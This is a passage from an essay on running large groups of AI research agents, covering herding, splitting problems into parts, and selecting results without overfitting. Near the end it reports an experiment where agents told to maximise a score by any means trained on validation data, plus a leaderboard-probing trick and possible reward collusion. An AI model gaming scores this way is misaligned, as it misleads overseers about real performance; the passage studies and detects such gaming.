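| Score at 90th percentile | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

Sharing reduced effort. Fewer people took part, and those who did reported working 10 hours instead of 14. Sharing also narrowed the search. Three experts classified every submission by which of ten basic techniques it combined. The group that shared throughout used fewer combinations, and its submissions were more concentrated on a few of them. The effective number of combinations, calculated as one over the sum of their squared shares, was about 7 with immediate sharing and 10 without. Some of the narrowing probably came from lower effort, since people who make fewer submissions also try fewer combinations.

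But the group that shared throughout produced by far the best program. Its members opened other people's code 1,359 times. They converged, and every approach they used ranked in the better half of those in the experiment. The group that opened its code after a week had the second-highest top score and the highest median.

Only one group worked under each rule, so a single talented entrant whose code everyone borrowed could account for much of the difference. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against concluding that early sharing generally gives better results. TopCoder insisted on showing everyone's scores and ranks, so even people who couldn't read each other's code knew how far behind they were. Innovation Growth Lab, a research group on innovation policy, concludes that early disclosure is more useful when an effective solution is already known, and that disclosure at the end is more useful when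 none exists. That fits this contest, where people could improve their solutions step by step with known techniques.

An overseer who sets the agents' budgets mostly avoids the loss of effort. The narrowing remains, and it depends on how readily agents follow each other.

### Why studies of networks disagree

Other researchers have asked how many colleagues' results each person should see. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists choosing between an established method and a new one that might be slightly better. Each scientist used whichever method looked better and saw only the results of the people linked to them. When everyone saw all the results, a run of bad luck could make the whole group drop the new method, and then nobody produced the data that would have corrected the mistake. Scientists arranged in a ring,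 each seeing two neighbours' results, took longer but more often reached the right answer. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman found that stubborn scientists could also stop a group from dropping the new method too soon, but that combining stubbornness with sparse communication could prevent the group from ever agreeing.

David Lazer and Allan Friedman found a similar pattern in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). Their simulated problem solvers copied a neighbour who was doing better, and otherwise tried a small change. The problem had many local peaks, meaning solutions that no small change improves but that are far from the best. Densely connected groups improved quickly but then got stuck on one peak, and the slower, sparsely connected groups ended with better solutions.

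Winter Mason and Duncan Watts later found the opposite with real people in *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012). They ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a map for the most valuable spot. Groups in which information spread quickly did better, even though features of the map should have favoured slow networks.

Differences between the tasks help reconcile these results. On Lazer and Friedman's landscape, the first good solution usually wasn't the best one, so copying it could leave the group stuck with a worse solution. Mason and Watts's landscape had one main peak among many poor spots, so once somebody found it, the others gained by hearing quickly. The length of the experiment also matters. Lazer and Friedman's dense networks were ahead early and fell behind only later, so a short experiment may end before a sparse network's advantage appears.

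The studies also varied different things. Zollman changed how many colleagues each person could see by comparing fully connected groups with rings. Mason and Watts gave everyone the same number of neighbours and changed only how fast news travelled across the group. How people copy may matter even more. In simulations published in 2016, Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic found that sparse networks did better than dense ones when people copied their best-performing contact, but worse when people copied the most common choice.

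*How Intermittent Breaks in Interaction Improve Collective Intelligence* (2018) suggests that occasional contact can combine the benefits of working alone and sharing answers. Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer gave groups of three people a route-planning puzzle over several rounds. In some groups, members always saw each other's answers, in some they never did, and in some they saw them only occasionally. The groups with occasional contact found the best route about as often as those with none, and their average answers were as good as those of groups in constant contact. Saving each person's own best answer for later reuse, much like constant contact, raised the average and reduced exploration. Many agent systems keep a "best program so far" that every agent starts from, so they may lose some exploration even if agents never exchange a message.

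### How strongly agents follow each other

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied agreement with no evidence at all. Each agent started with one of two arbitrary opinions. One at a time, the agents saw everyone's current opinion and chose again. The prompts didn't ask them to agree, yet in many groups all of them ended up with the same opinion. The probability that an agent picks the first option is roughly

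P = ½(1 + tanh(βm))

Here m is the share of agents holding the first option minus the share holding the second, and β is what the researchers call the majority force. Suppose the group is split 60 to 40, so m is 0.2. With β = 1, an agent picks the majority option about 60% of the time and the split barely changes. With β = 3.5, an agent picks it 80% of the time, so the majority grows with every choice.

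The force usually weakened in larger groups. Agreement became very unlikely beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and about 80 for GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached it with 1,000, the largest group tested. Those models are old now. Neither option was better, so the agents also lost nothing by agreeing. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports on the version published in Science Advances in 2026 and quotes De Marzo's own caution that the experiment doesn't show agents can work together on complex tasks.

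When agents have evidence of their own, stronger models seem to follow the crowd less. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had 13 models recommend songs from only their titles and lyrics. Each model played thousands of agents, which chose in turn. Some agents saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song, and others did not. The researchers measured how far each group's recommendations differed from those of isolated agents, and compared the results with Music Lab, a 2006 experiment on people.

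When counts were shown, the models moved about nine times as far as people had. When the list also put the most popular songs first, they moved about four times as far. Models with higher scores on a general intelligence index moved less, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure. The larger difference was that people's choices drifted back over time towards the songs they would have liked anyway, in 15 of 16 groups, while the models' choices mostly didn't. The comparison with people is loose because Music Lab used real recordings and downloads. Neither experiment had a right answer.

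Newer models still herd on a task closer to research. Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, gave 1,000 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol the abstracts of all 114 research articles that the American Economic Review published in 2025, and asked which they would read in full. The agents were split into ten communities of 100, and in five of these each agent saw how many earlier agents had chosen each article. Those five communities covered 53 articles on average, while the five without counts covered 75.

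The ranking of articles was nearly the same either way. Counts mainly removed articles that few agents would have picked without them. In a second experiment, Chupilkin gave randomly selected articles five false selections before the first agent arrived. Later agents chose those articles 60% of the time, compared with 14% for the rest.

The controlled trials in the 936-agent study are the closest to a real research run. Maier reports that showing agents each other's scores made them converge on an early leader instead of exploring. He gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. A score is better evidence than a popularity count, and moving to the leader is sometimes right. But an early leader has often had more tuning than its rivals, and the first working version of a better idea may well score lower.

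Maier adds that the agents' chains of citations were no deeper than expected by chance. A shared workspace can apparently cause herding without producing much cumulative work.

### Systems that share on purpose

Some developers let agents see nearly all of each other's work and try to manage the consequences. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a system of nine agents that all read the same record. It contains the best program so far, a log of every experiment, lists of dead ends, and a forum where agents criticise proposals before anyone uses computing time on them. Three agents propose experiments and six run them. If progress stalls, the agents reopen discussion and may form new teams around other directions.

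Gao and colleagues then switched off parts of the system while keeping the amount of computing for experiments fixed. In one version, agents shared the record but couldn't comment on each other's proposals and results. In another, each agent worked alone.

| Task | Working alone | Shared record, no comments | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a drug's heart risk (higher is better) | 0.853 | 0.819 | 0.867 |
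| Communication between cells (higher is better) | 0.435 | 0.908 | 0.924 |
| Drug binding to blood proteins (higher is better) | 0.784 | 0.714 | 0.873 |
| Training a language model (lower is better) | 0.9833 | 0.9814 | 0.9777 |

Full sharing did best every time, but the gain ranged from very small to more than double. On two of the four tasks, agents that shared a record without discussing it did worse than agents working alone. This could be because agents herded on the shared best program, or it could be chance. The experiments also didn't hold token use equal, and agents that discuss their work use more tokens.

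In another of their tests, knowing what had already failed wasn't enough to help a single agent find improvements. The full system and the single agent both started from the same well-tuned program and the same list of dead ends. The full system found 7 improvements in 93 experiments, while the single agent found none in 100. The single agent kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values, and it never proposed the change that gave the full system its first improvement.

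*MACC* (Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima, 2026) proposes a shared workspace for agents that belong to different organisations and so have reasons to hide their work. Agents would post models, settings, intermediate results and attempts to reproduce other agents' results. When one agent reproduces another's result, both would earn a reward, which gives agents a reason to document their work properly. Oyama and colleagues point out that two agents could collude to collect the reward. MACC is a design for experiments and has no results yet. An overseer who owns all the agents can require them to share their work, but may still want them to try reproducing each other's results.

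### Choosing a sharing rule

Agents should usually start without seeing each other's work. Little is lost by this while they are still proposing approaches, and it shows the overseer what they would do on their own. Isolation also makes sense when agents are supposed to confirm a result. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a run with about ten thousand agents in which one laboratory reported a way to train language models with about 30% less computing. Several laboratories that never exchanged a message tested the claim behind this method and didn't all reach the same answer. If they had read each other's drafts, the disagreement might never have appeared. But in a long search, permanent isolation wastes too much work.

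Sharing only failures suits a search in which attempts use a lot of resources and most of them fail. Agents avoid repeating each other's failures, and they don't all converge on the leading approach because they can't see which one it is. But a list of failures can also lead agents to avoid approaches that could still work. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of 16 agents saw a report that showed no successes for one option. The option had started working again by the second round, but agents tried it only if their instructions had explained that recovery was possible. In research, an approach often fails because of a bug or a short time limit, so each entry should record what the agent tried, why it failed and what would justify another attempt.

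Delayed sharing is attractive when the deadline is fixed and no solution is known. Agents work alone for a set period and then see all of each other's work, as in the contest group that opened its code after a week. The period should be long enough for each approach to reach a working version, since agents may otherwise abandon slower approaches as soon as they see the scores.

Sharing in rounds repeats this cycle and is probably the best default for a long run. Asaria and colleagues hold internal conferences at intervals, so that agents can test different approaches before any of them learns which one is ahead. They consider the right interval an open question and haven't yet compared their system with others on the same budget. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer's evidence from people supports rounds, but it comes from groups of three. OpenAI's researchers did something similar when they passed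 insights between groups in the Navier–Stokes run. An overseer can also filter what agents share in each round. In the system that *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes, a paper enters the shared archive only after a reviewing agent accepts it. That may slow the spread of false results, which is another risk of a shared workspace.

Full sharing works best when agents already have a good approach, a program can score improvements, and time is short. How an overseer displays the shared work also matters. Hashemi and colleagues found that listing popular items first increased herding in 12 of 13 models, compared with showing the same counts in random order. An overseer can let agents read each other's code, data and reasons without showing them a leaderboard or how many others have adopted an approach. In the cascade model, this corresponds to seeing others'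 test results rather than only their choices.

### Noticing that herding has begun

If most agents move to one approach, the approach may be good. The overseer needs to know whether they would have chosen it without seeing each other's work, so it is worth keeping some agents, perhaps one in ten, isolated throughout the run. Suppose the isolated agents spread over four approaches in the proportions 40, 30, 20 and 10%, while 85% of the connected ones use a single approach and the rest divide evenly among the other three. The effective number of approaches, e^H, where H is the Shannon entropy of the proportions, is 3.6 for the isolated agents and 1.8 for the connected ones. That gap is a reason to check why the connected agents moved. If they can point to an experiment, sharing has worked as intended, but if they mention only that others are using the approach, they are probably herding.

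Another check is to run several separate groups with the same instructions. In the song experiment, isolated agents produced almost the same ranking each time, but groups that could see the counts often ended up with different favourites. If three groups of agents each become confident in a different approach, early luck probably decided at least two of those choices.

The timing of agents' choices can also reveal herding. Hashemi and colleagues compared the choices of the first 30 agents in each group with those of later agents. For all 13 models, when the lists put popular songs first, the early choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal to isolated agents did. An overseer can look for the same pattern in the logs, or test for it directly by taking two approaches with similar results and randomly choosing which one agents see first. If the approach shown first keeps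 attracting many more agents, the overseer should hide the scores for a while and assign some fresh agents to the neglected approaches.

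## Splitting one problem into parts that many contributors can solve

Agents that explore different directions may still each be attempting the whole problem. An overseer can instead split the problem so that each agent solves one part and somebody joins the parts. That could let a thousand agents finish a problem too long for any one of them. But many research problems have no obvious parts, and if the overseer splits a problem badly, agents can spend weeks on parts that turn out to be unnecessary.

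### What makes a problem divisible

A problem splits well if a single contributor can finish each part, the parts have clear interfaces, and deciding whether to accept a finished part takes little effort. An interface is an exact statement of what one part supplies to another. For example, one mathematician can assume a stated inequality and work on the next step without knowing how another will prove the inequality.

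Checking parts reliably before accepting them matters more as the number of parts grows. If a proof needs all of its 50 parts, and each accepted part independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, there is about a 40% chance that at least one is wrong. Reviewers can lower that figure by checking each part more carefully, but doing so 50 times is practical only if each check takes little effort.

Some parts also have to wait for others. Say the parts take W hours of work in total, and the longest chain in which each part needs the one before it takes L hours. However many agents there are, they need at least L hours. If N equally fast agents never sit idle while a part is ready, they need at most

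L + (W − L)/N

If a problem splits into 100 one-hour parts, and the longest chain of parts that must be done in order is 20, one agent takes 100 hours, 10 agents take between 20 and 28, and 1,000 agents take 20. Going from 10 agents to 1,000 saves at most eight hours.

### A proof written in blog comments

By 2009, scientists and birdwatchers were already doing small parts of larger projects online. Scientific American recounts that Gowers instead wanted the first Polymath project to tackle a hard problem that did not divide into such parts.

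Gowers tried to split the problem into parts anyway, with rules that asked for small, unfinished ideas. He hoped that participants could break every big idea into a sequence of small ones, and he welcomed even stupid suggestions. Participants were to go off and work alone only if the others agreed.

Counts of participants differ because they cover different periods. Prospect's *go figure* gives almost 30 people and some 800 significant contributions in the first five weeks, while the Daily Bruin (2009) gives more than 50 mathematicians and 1,000 comments over six months. According to Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL*, six people, all professional mathematicians, did most of the work. Cranshaw and Kittur (2011), in *The polymath project*, also found that a small share of the participants wrote most of the content, but that almost everyone contributed something influential. An overseer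 who kept only the most productive contributors might therefore lose more than the other contributors' share of the comments suggests.

Cranshaw and Kittur concluded that leadership was important too. Gowers and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave different approaches their own threads and blocks of comment numbers, and summarized the discussion as it went on. Even so, the finished argument was scattered across hundreds of comments, and turning it into a paper took much longer than finding it.

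The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *update on the polymath project*, compared these summaries with a tree of moves that Irina Krush maintained when a crowd on the internet played chess against Garry Kasparov. The tree held much of the best current thinking, so newcomers could join without reading everything written earlier. Every fresh agent in a parallel run is in the same position as those newcomers.

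### Prime gaps, and the projects that stalled

In May 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes are less than 70 million apart. Polymath8 set out to lower that number. Zhang's argument happened to have three steps with very clean interfaces:

1. Show that primes are spread evenly enough among certain sequences, and express how evenly as a number.
2. Use that number to find a k such that every suitable pattern of k whole numbers, shifted along the number line, catches at least two primes infinitely often. (A pattern is suitable if, for every prime p, it misses at least one remainder on division by p.)
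3. Find the narrowest suitable pattern of k numbers. Its width is the new bound.

People working on the third step needed to know only k, and a short program could check any pattern they found. Those working on the first step needed much more expertise, but they too could hand over their result as a number. A public table of records showed everyone the current bound.

| | k | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
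| Zhang, May 2013 | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 |
| Polymath8, July 2013 | 632 | 4,680 |
| James Maynard, November 2013 | 105 | 600 |
| Polymath8, using Maynard's method, 2014 | 50 | 246 |

Maynard, working separately, redesigned the second step so that it needed only a theorem from the 1960s as input. The project's hard work on the first step therefore no longer affected the bound. Tao independently found a similar method at about the same time. Splitting the problem had helped people improve Zhang's argument quickly, but it also encouraged them to keep its structure.

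Other Polymath projects did less well. Polymath5 stalled without solving the Erdős discrepancy problem, though it contributed to Tao's 2015 proof, as the Heidelberg Laureate Forum notes in *Doing maths on the internet*. Polymath12 ended without proving Rota's basis conjecture, a question about rearranging vectors. Such collaborations never became mainstream, which Kittur explains in Inverse's *Dream Teams* by saying the original was "a bit of a perfect storm" that came when people were trying out new ways to work together online.

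That may explain the lack of imitators, but not why Polymath8 flourished four years later. Its participants could tell within hours whether an idea had lowered the bound. Participants in the stalled projects produced plenty of ideas and reformulations but had no agreed way to tell which were progress, and I suspect this is why many of them drifted away. Polymath1 had no bound to lower either, but Gowers had started it with a fairly specific plan.

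### Twenty-two million small questions

The Equational Theories Project, which Tao launched in September 2024, began with a problem that was already divided into separate questions. A magma is a set with an operation, written ◇, that combines any two members into a member of the set, such as the integers with subtraction. A law is an equation that holds for every choice of members, such as the commutative law x ◇ y = y ◇ x. There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times. For each ordered pair of these laws, contributors had to determine whether every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second, which makes 22,028,942 questions.

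Bolan, Breitner and colleagues report in *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) that by 14 April 2025 more than fifty contributors had settled which of 4,694 algebraic laws imply which others. A single magma (a set with a binary operation) that obeys one law and breaks another shows that the first doesn't imply the second. Averaging two numbers, for instance, is commutative but not associative, so commutativity doesn't imply associativity. A magma that obeys 1,000 of the laws and breaks the other 3,694 refutes 3.7 million implications at once. Contributors searched every magma with two to four members, which took 165 processor-hours, and 524 of these magmas refuted about 13.6 million of the 13.9 million false implications.

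The reduction was even greater for the 8.2 million true implications. Contributors needed to prove only 10,657 of them directly, and the rest followed from the rule that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Automated theorem provers, which search for proofs by mechanical rules and are much older than language models, could find all the direct proofs quickly.

By 16 October only 362 questions remained, and those took another six months. Around two dozen needed their own specially designed constructions. The hardest took several months, and several people wrote its Lean proof, which is just over 4,000 lines long. Bolan and colleagues think the range of difficulty helped. A technique that failed on a hard question usually settled some easier ones, which showed its inventor that it worked and gave the project a tool to use later.

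The language models of 2024 and early 2025 did little of this work. ChatGPT once guessed a set of rewriting rules that settled every implication from one law, but otherwise models mostly helped people write code. Agents have since proved far harder theorems and could probably take over much of the difficult remainder.

On an earlier Lean project, Tao had kept the list of who was doing what by hand. The new project automated most of it:

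1. An organiser posts a task.
2. A contributor reserves it with a comment (the project's word is "claims"), and a script prevents anyone else from reserving it at the same time.
3. The contributor submits the work, or releases the task for someone else.
4. Programs compile and recheck the proof, and a maintainer reviews the submission.
5. If all is well, a maintainer adds it to the shared code, and the task closes.

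Most of the contributors did not know each other well, and some had no graduate training in mathematics. In the earlier Polymath projects, people had to read every contribution before building on it, which would have been unworkable here. Lean checked every step, so nobody had to trust a proof's author. This was useful because many of the informal proofs contained real errors.

Maintainers still had to read the theorem statements written for Lean, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. They also had to check the other software used with Lean. More than once, contributors misplaced "for all" in the input to an automated prover and got false proofs that seemed to settle a question about finite magmas, which was still open when they wrote their paper.

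Bolan and colleagues wish they had recruited more maintainers before announcing the project. Because there were only a few at the start, reviews suffered and some poor design choices became too hard to undo. Contributors developed a theory of one kind of magma before noticing that Lean's standard library already had it.

### Dividing up the work of understanding

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends it to a family of related functions. He had found it with Claude. Independent programs soon confirmed the proof, but it is about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. Leo Torres reports in *No. 035* (2026) of his newsletter on AI and science that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

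Four days later the mathematicians Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed G.R.H. Polymath. According to Torres's *No. 036* (2026), they want to bring the checking and simplifying into one place, write a version for human readers, work out how the argument relates to earlier papers and examine any new ideas it contains. The project starts with a proof that people do not yet understand, whereas earlier Polymath projects started with a statement to prove.

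Shortening the proof was fast. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that on 25 November Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. Agents can try any cut because a machine can check whether the shorter proof still proves the same theorems, but that check can't show whether the result is easier to understand. Sernau's group also posted a readable edition, which is longer, at about 300,000 lines.

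Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has been writing a guide in ordinary mathematical language with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. Version 2, from 22 November, has 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and some simpler estimates, and reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. If these hypotheses match what the Lean code proves, they would make good tasks, because a volunteer could take one and look for a readable argument, knowing that some proof exists.

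*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) is a dependency plan that readers drew up after the proof was written. It has 14 components and links to the Lean source. Programs have separately checked that the final, analytic part of the argument implies the Riemann hypothesis if the hard estimate it relies on is true, so one group can study the analysis while another studies the estimate.

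But people's understanding of separate parts can't be combined the way proofs can. If fourteen people each understand one component, somebody still has to learn all fourteen to explain the whole. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, suggests that authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that a proof nobody can explain is incomplete even if a machine has verified it. By that standard, the Riemann proof was incomplete when Alpöge released it. Alpöge seems to agree, since he calls it "a step" and intends to explain it and write it up properly.

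Tao also gives a reason to be careful about leaving the writing to agents. In a human proof, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows the reader where the author struggled. In a polished AI text, routine and difficult steps may look equally easy. Volunteers on G.R.H. Polymath could restore some of this information by marking where they got stuck.

A collection of separate results is easier to divide among contributors than one enormous argument. In October OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, with write-ups that can be hard to follow and lack citations. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) have invited students, professors and enthusiasts to improve the write-ups, and are recruiting reviewers by area of mathematics. Each write-up can be a separate task. Expert attention is still scarce, however, and an overseer who adds agents only to the proving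 stage will make the wait for experts longer.

### How agent systems divide work

Many agent systems avoid dependencies altogether. The mouse-brain run had about as many agents as disrupted genes, and an agent studying one gene did not have to wait for another to finish. OpenAI split the Navier–Stokes problem by possible answer, which also let groups start at once. The most useful dependency, on the Euler result, emerged only during the run.

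Other systems split the research process instead of the problem. *Clarus* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that takes a project through six phases: exploring ideas, comparing one idea with earlier work, designing a study, building it, running experiments and writing the paper. Each phase has its own graph of tasks, and each task leaves a record of who did it, what they submitted and whether it passed an audit. These records make a project easier to trace. But the phases run in sequence, so extra agents can speed up the work only within a phase. Accepting a phase also takes judgement, because no program can decide whether an idea deserves an experiment.

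A team can also split work by role. Torres describes a team in a protein design competition that divided its agents' work among a coordinator, an executor and a reviewer. The reviewer helped but didn't guarantee correct work, because the agents shared assumptions. Splitting work this way also doesn't make the problem smaller, since the executor still has to solve all of it.

### Running a split problem

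An overseer should begin with a dependency plan that lists the parts, the exact statement each must supply, and which parts need which others. Before work on the parts starts, one agent should check that together they would be enough to solve the whole problem. In Lean, the agent can write the parts as assumptions and prove the final result from them, as readers of the Riemann proof did for its last stage. In an experimental project, it can run the final analysis on invented data. If the check fails, the overseer has lost a few hours instead of the whole budget.

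Sometimes nobody knows enough at the start to plan how to divide the problem. Lean projects usually start from a known proof, so organisers can list every lemma in advance. The Equational Theories Project had no such proofs, so its organisers tracked which questions were still open, and contributors wrote detailed plans for the hard ones as they worked on them.

Next, the overseer should try methods that take little compute on every part and give agents only what is left. A rough predictor can help choose the methods. Bolan and colleagues trained a small neural network on half a per cent of the implications, and it predicted the rest with 98.9% accuracy. It still made about 240,000 mistakes, so its predictions can't serve as proofs, but an agent could use them to decide whether to look first for a proof or for a counterexample.

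For the remaining tasks, a program should handle task reservations. The agents that built the same features twice within 13 minutes had shared notes, but nothing stopped both from starting. Reservations should also expire, because a crashed agent will not release its task. One agent per task is sensible for routine work, but the overseer may want several on a hard part that holds up many others. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 83%. Copies of one model will gain less, because their attempts are not fully independent.

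The run also needs integrators, people or agents who fit finished parts together, review changes to shared definitions and rewrite the plan when a part proves impossible. Suppose 1,000 agents each finish a part every five hours, and an integrator can handle ten parts an hour. The overseer then needs 20 integrators, or fewer if a machine check reduces what they have to read. With too few integrators, agents will build on outdated parts.

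Finally, someone has to write regular summaries. In the Equational Theories Project, the dashboards drew directly on the Lean code, so they showed what contributors had proved. They couldn't show why an approach had failed or which ideas looked promising. The main organiser also kept a daily log during the busiest period. An overseer could have one agent write a similar log after each round and give it to every new agent. The log should also list tasks that no longer matter, so that agents release them.

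### Problems that resist splitting

Bolan and colleagues contrast their project with traditional mathematics, where people usually face a few extremely hard problems and incomplete work is difficult to turn into a clean result. An agent halfway through such a problem may have nothing that another agent can check or use.

In other cases, finding the parts is most of the work. Torres, summarising Quanta Magazine, contrasts the months of repeated, expert-guided work behind the Riemann proof with OpenAI's 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge had guided Claude to a setting that resembled a simpler problem they understood. Claude then suggested controlling a sum of length X by applying a known construction roughly √X times in a row, far more times than a mathematician would expect. Nobody could have written down the parts of the proof before that suggestion, though much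 of the remaining work may well have been divisible afterwards.

Guo and colleagues point out that doing research can also change the question being studied. When that happens, agents may keep finishing tasks for the old question, and each task will still pass its checks. An overseer should therefore let a few agents work on the whole problem without assigning them a part. An agent assigned only to improve the first step of an argument is unlikely to discover, as Maynard did, that the argument works without that improvement.

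## Selecting and combining results

A run that splits its problem well ends with parts that fit together. Most runs also produce results that compete, overlap or disagree, and the overseer has to turn them into something usable. Depending on the results, this can mean one of three jobs:

- **Picking** the best of several rival candidates, such as the fastest of 1,000 programs.
- **Pooling** many estimates of one quantity, such as a drug's effect, into a single estimate with an honest margin of error.
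- **Merging** partial results into one product, such as a program that includes several agents' improvements.

A method of selecting or combining results that works for one task can fail badly for another. Averaging two programs won't produce one that runs, and picking the largest of a hundred estimates of a drug's effect will almost certainly overstate the effect.

### Why the winning score is too high

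Suppose 1,000 agents each submit a candidate, and the candidates' true quality follows a normal distribution. Each score is the true quality plus a random error, perhaps because the test has few examples. If the error has the same standard deviation as true quality, the standard deviation of the scores is √2, or about 1.41, times that of true quality.

As in the earlier best-of-N calculation, the highest of 1,000 draws averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score is about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. But only half of the variance in scores comes from quality, so the winner's true quality is on average about half its score, or 2.3.

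This can happen even if nobody cheats. The test is right on average for any one candidate, but choosing the top score selects for good luck as well as good quality. If the test's error has standard deviation σ, the winner's score averages 3.24 × √(1 + σ²), while its true quality averages 3.24/√(1 + σ²).

| Error compared with true variation | Winner's score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|
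| None | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Half as large | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Equally large | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Twice as large | 7.2 | 1.4 |

When scoring error is as large as the true variation among candidates, the winner from 1,000 candidates is only as good as the winner from fewer than 60 would be with exact scoring. An overseer with a noisy test may therefore gain more from improving the test than from adding agents.

Testing the winner again on fresh data corrects the estimate. The new error is independent of the first, so the second score averages 2.3. A second test can also improve the choice. Retesting the top 50 candidates and picking the one with the highest average of its two scores raises the winner's expected quality from 2.3 to about 2.6, nearly as much as testing all 1,000 twice would. But that winner's two scores average about 4.0, which is again too high because the second test helped select it. The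 published figure should come from a third test that played no part in the choice.

*cua-speedrun* (2026) describes an extreme case. The researchers wanted to predict a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from its results on 32 of them. They had a coding agent search for a good way to choose the 32, and showed it the prediction error across six models after each attempt. Over 34 attempts, that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

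### Public and private leaderboards

Kaggle, a company that has hosted machine-learning contests since 2010, deals with this problem by splitting each test set into a public and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for the whole set without knowing which examples belong to which part. Kaggle posts their scores on the public part immediately, but withholds their scores on the private part until the contest ends, then uses those to decide the winners.

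The public scores need this backup because each one reveals a little about the hidden answers. Suppose the public part has 1,000 yes-or-no answers. A contestant submits 200 sets of random guesses and reverses all the answers in every set that scores below 50%. If the contestant then combines the 200 sets by taking the majority answer to each question, the result will score about 64% on the public part. It would still score about 50% on the private part, because the contestant has learned nothing about the problem.

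In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a leaderboard that is much harder to exploit. It reports a new score only if the submission beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score, so contestants can't learn from small, lucky fluctuations. On an ordinary public leaderboard, the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies it by 10. The same increase raises Blum and Hardt's upper bound on the Ladder's error by only about 26%.

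Contestants mostly don't exploit the public scores this badly. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It found little overfitting, which here means tuning a program to the particular examples in the test. Even among the top tenth of submissions, the gap in accuracy was typically under one percentage point. The contests with larger gaps had unusual tests. One had only 90 public examples, another used brain recordings from seven people, and in a third the organisers hadn't split the examples at random.

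Small tests that stay in use for years deserve more suspicion. By 2024 the ARC Prize, a contest based on visual puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores against the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). A thousand agents could reach that number in an afternoon by requesting ten scores each.

### Scoring agents on data they cannot see

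Agents that see only scores seem to behave much like Kaggle's contestants. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents build models for eight datasets, with up to several hundred rounds of feedback. The agents' scores on the validation data, which guided their search, stayed close to their scores on data not used in the search.

In another version of the experiment, the agents learned only whether each new model had beaten the best so far, not its score. They did at least as well on all eight datasets as they had with scores. The yes-or-no replies carried so little information that the researchers could put a guaranteed limit on the overfitting. With 5,000 validation examples, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, the measured accuracy is within about 5 percentage points of the true accuracy, with 95% confidence.

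The validation sets had at least 5,000 examples each, whereas the agent in *cua-speedrun* was fitting its methods to six models. This probably explains why the *cua-speedrun* search overfitted and the others did not. An overseer should therefore count the independent cases in a test before trusting it, because even a million measurements may amount to little more than seven cases if they come from seven people.

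Bertran and colleagues also provoked overfitting on purpose, by letting agents read the validation examples and telling them to maximise the score by any means. Some agents trained their models on those examples. Of the 102 models that set a new record, 38 did more than 10% better on the validation data than on unseen data. The researchers then had an agent summarise each winning method in at most 128 tokens, and asked a fresh agent to rebuild the model from only the summary and the training data. The rebuilt models fell short for all 38 of the overfitted models, but for only 6 of the other 64. A summary that short can usually describe a good method, but it can't hold the answers to thousands of test examples. An overseer can use the same check on a suspicious winner.

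Consistent scoring can matter more than secrecy. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, ran eight agents at a time on 30 past Kaggle contests. They divided the available data into three parts:

1. Agents trained on 80% of the data.
2. A separate program used another 10% to score every candidate, and showed the agents only the score.
3. The system chose the final entry using the last 10%, which had played no part in the search.

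In a comparison version, agents chose their own test data and reported their own scores. That version beat 57% of human entrants after 24 hours and 56% after 72 hours. With hidden and consistent scoring, the system beat 72% of entrants after 24 hours and 76% after 72 hours, even though its agents had less data to train on.

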